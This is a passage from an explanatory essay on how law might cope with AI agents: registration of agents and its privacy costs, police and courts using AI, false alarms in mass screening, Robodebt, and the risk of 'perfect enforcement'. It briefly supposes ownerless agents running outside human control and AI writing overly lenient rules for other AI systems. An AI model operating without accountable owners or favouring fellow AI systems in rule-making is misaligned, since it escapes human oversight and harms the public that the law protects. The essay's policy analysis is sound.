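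That would greatly reduce privacy. A nurse who wants to send a journalist documents about dangerous treatment might not do it if every account can be traced to a name. Chan and colleagues also warn that stolen records of an ID's activity could help attackers choose valuable targets. A trusted company could hold the names and tell websites only that a real person is present, and Ruth could use a different ID at each shop so that the shops cannot combine their records. These measures protect her from the map dealer, but not from the company that holds her name or from a government that can force the company to reveal it.

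Requiring agents to identify themselves would also make the web less open. A student who writes a small agent to compare bus timetables may not want to pay for registration or post a bond. Once every agent identifies itself, a large store can admit its own agents and shut out its competitors'. A law that requires identification should therefore also limit the reasons for which a dominant website may refuse an identified agent.

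The best compromise is probably to require registration for a few activities that can do serious damage, such as moving money, renting large amounts of computing power or changing government records. Reading a public web page would need no ID, so most people could still use the web anonymously. Registration would not stop ownerless software that already has what it needs, but it would make new ownerless agents harder to sustain.

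### Police and courts that use AI

Institutions could also keep pace by using AI themselves. In the invented example of ten investigators facing 100,000 offences, the chance of punishment would go back to 15% if AI let each investigator solve 1,500 cases a year instead of 15.

American police forces already use software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Kolt describes other possible or likely uses, such as finding tax evasion and benefit fraud, or watching street cameras and issuing traffic tickets. Some American federal judges use AI for research and drafting. Two of them admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used it in rulings that contained errors, including invented material.

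Even a very accurate detection system makes many mistakes when it screens everybody. Suppose it checks 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 99% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest payments. That gives 990 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. Checking every alarm soon overwhelms investigators, but if they don't check, innocent people have to prove their innocence.

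Australia has seen the second outcome. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government estimated welfare recipients' incomes by averaging and automatically demanded money back. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. Blycha and colleagues cite the scheme as a case of automated decisions causing harm at scale. The program was far simpler than an AI agent, and the main fault was in the rule officials gave it. A faster and more capable system would have applied the same bad rule to more people.

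Kolt is more worried about a system that makes no mistakes. Many laws are tolerable partly because police miss most small offences. AI could allow what the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain called "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities detect and punish every violation. People could no longer break an unjust law in protest, as American civil rights activists did when they sat at segregated lunch counters. Someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might face punishment before a judge heard the case. Whoever controlled the system, whether a government or the company that built it, could choose whom to exempt.

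Courts and legislatures face a similar danger if they rely on a few models. A bias in one model could then appear in a statute, in the police decision to enforce it and in the judgment that upholds it. Kolt calls this a "legal monoculture". AI could also change rules faster than people can learn them, or write overly lenient rules for other AI systems. In an early and benign example of AI writing rules for AI, Anthropic lists several Claude models as authors in Claude's constitution.

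A legislature can reduce these dangers by deciding in advance which offences AI may look for, and by requiring a person to approve each charge. That person should have to examine each case, because an official who signs 1,000 charges a day is not reviewing them. Police could also use AI mainly to identify which offences share an operator, so that a few investigators could pursue those operators without anyone watching every payment in the country.
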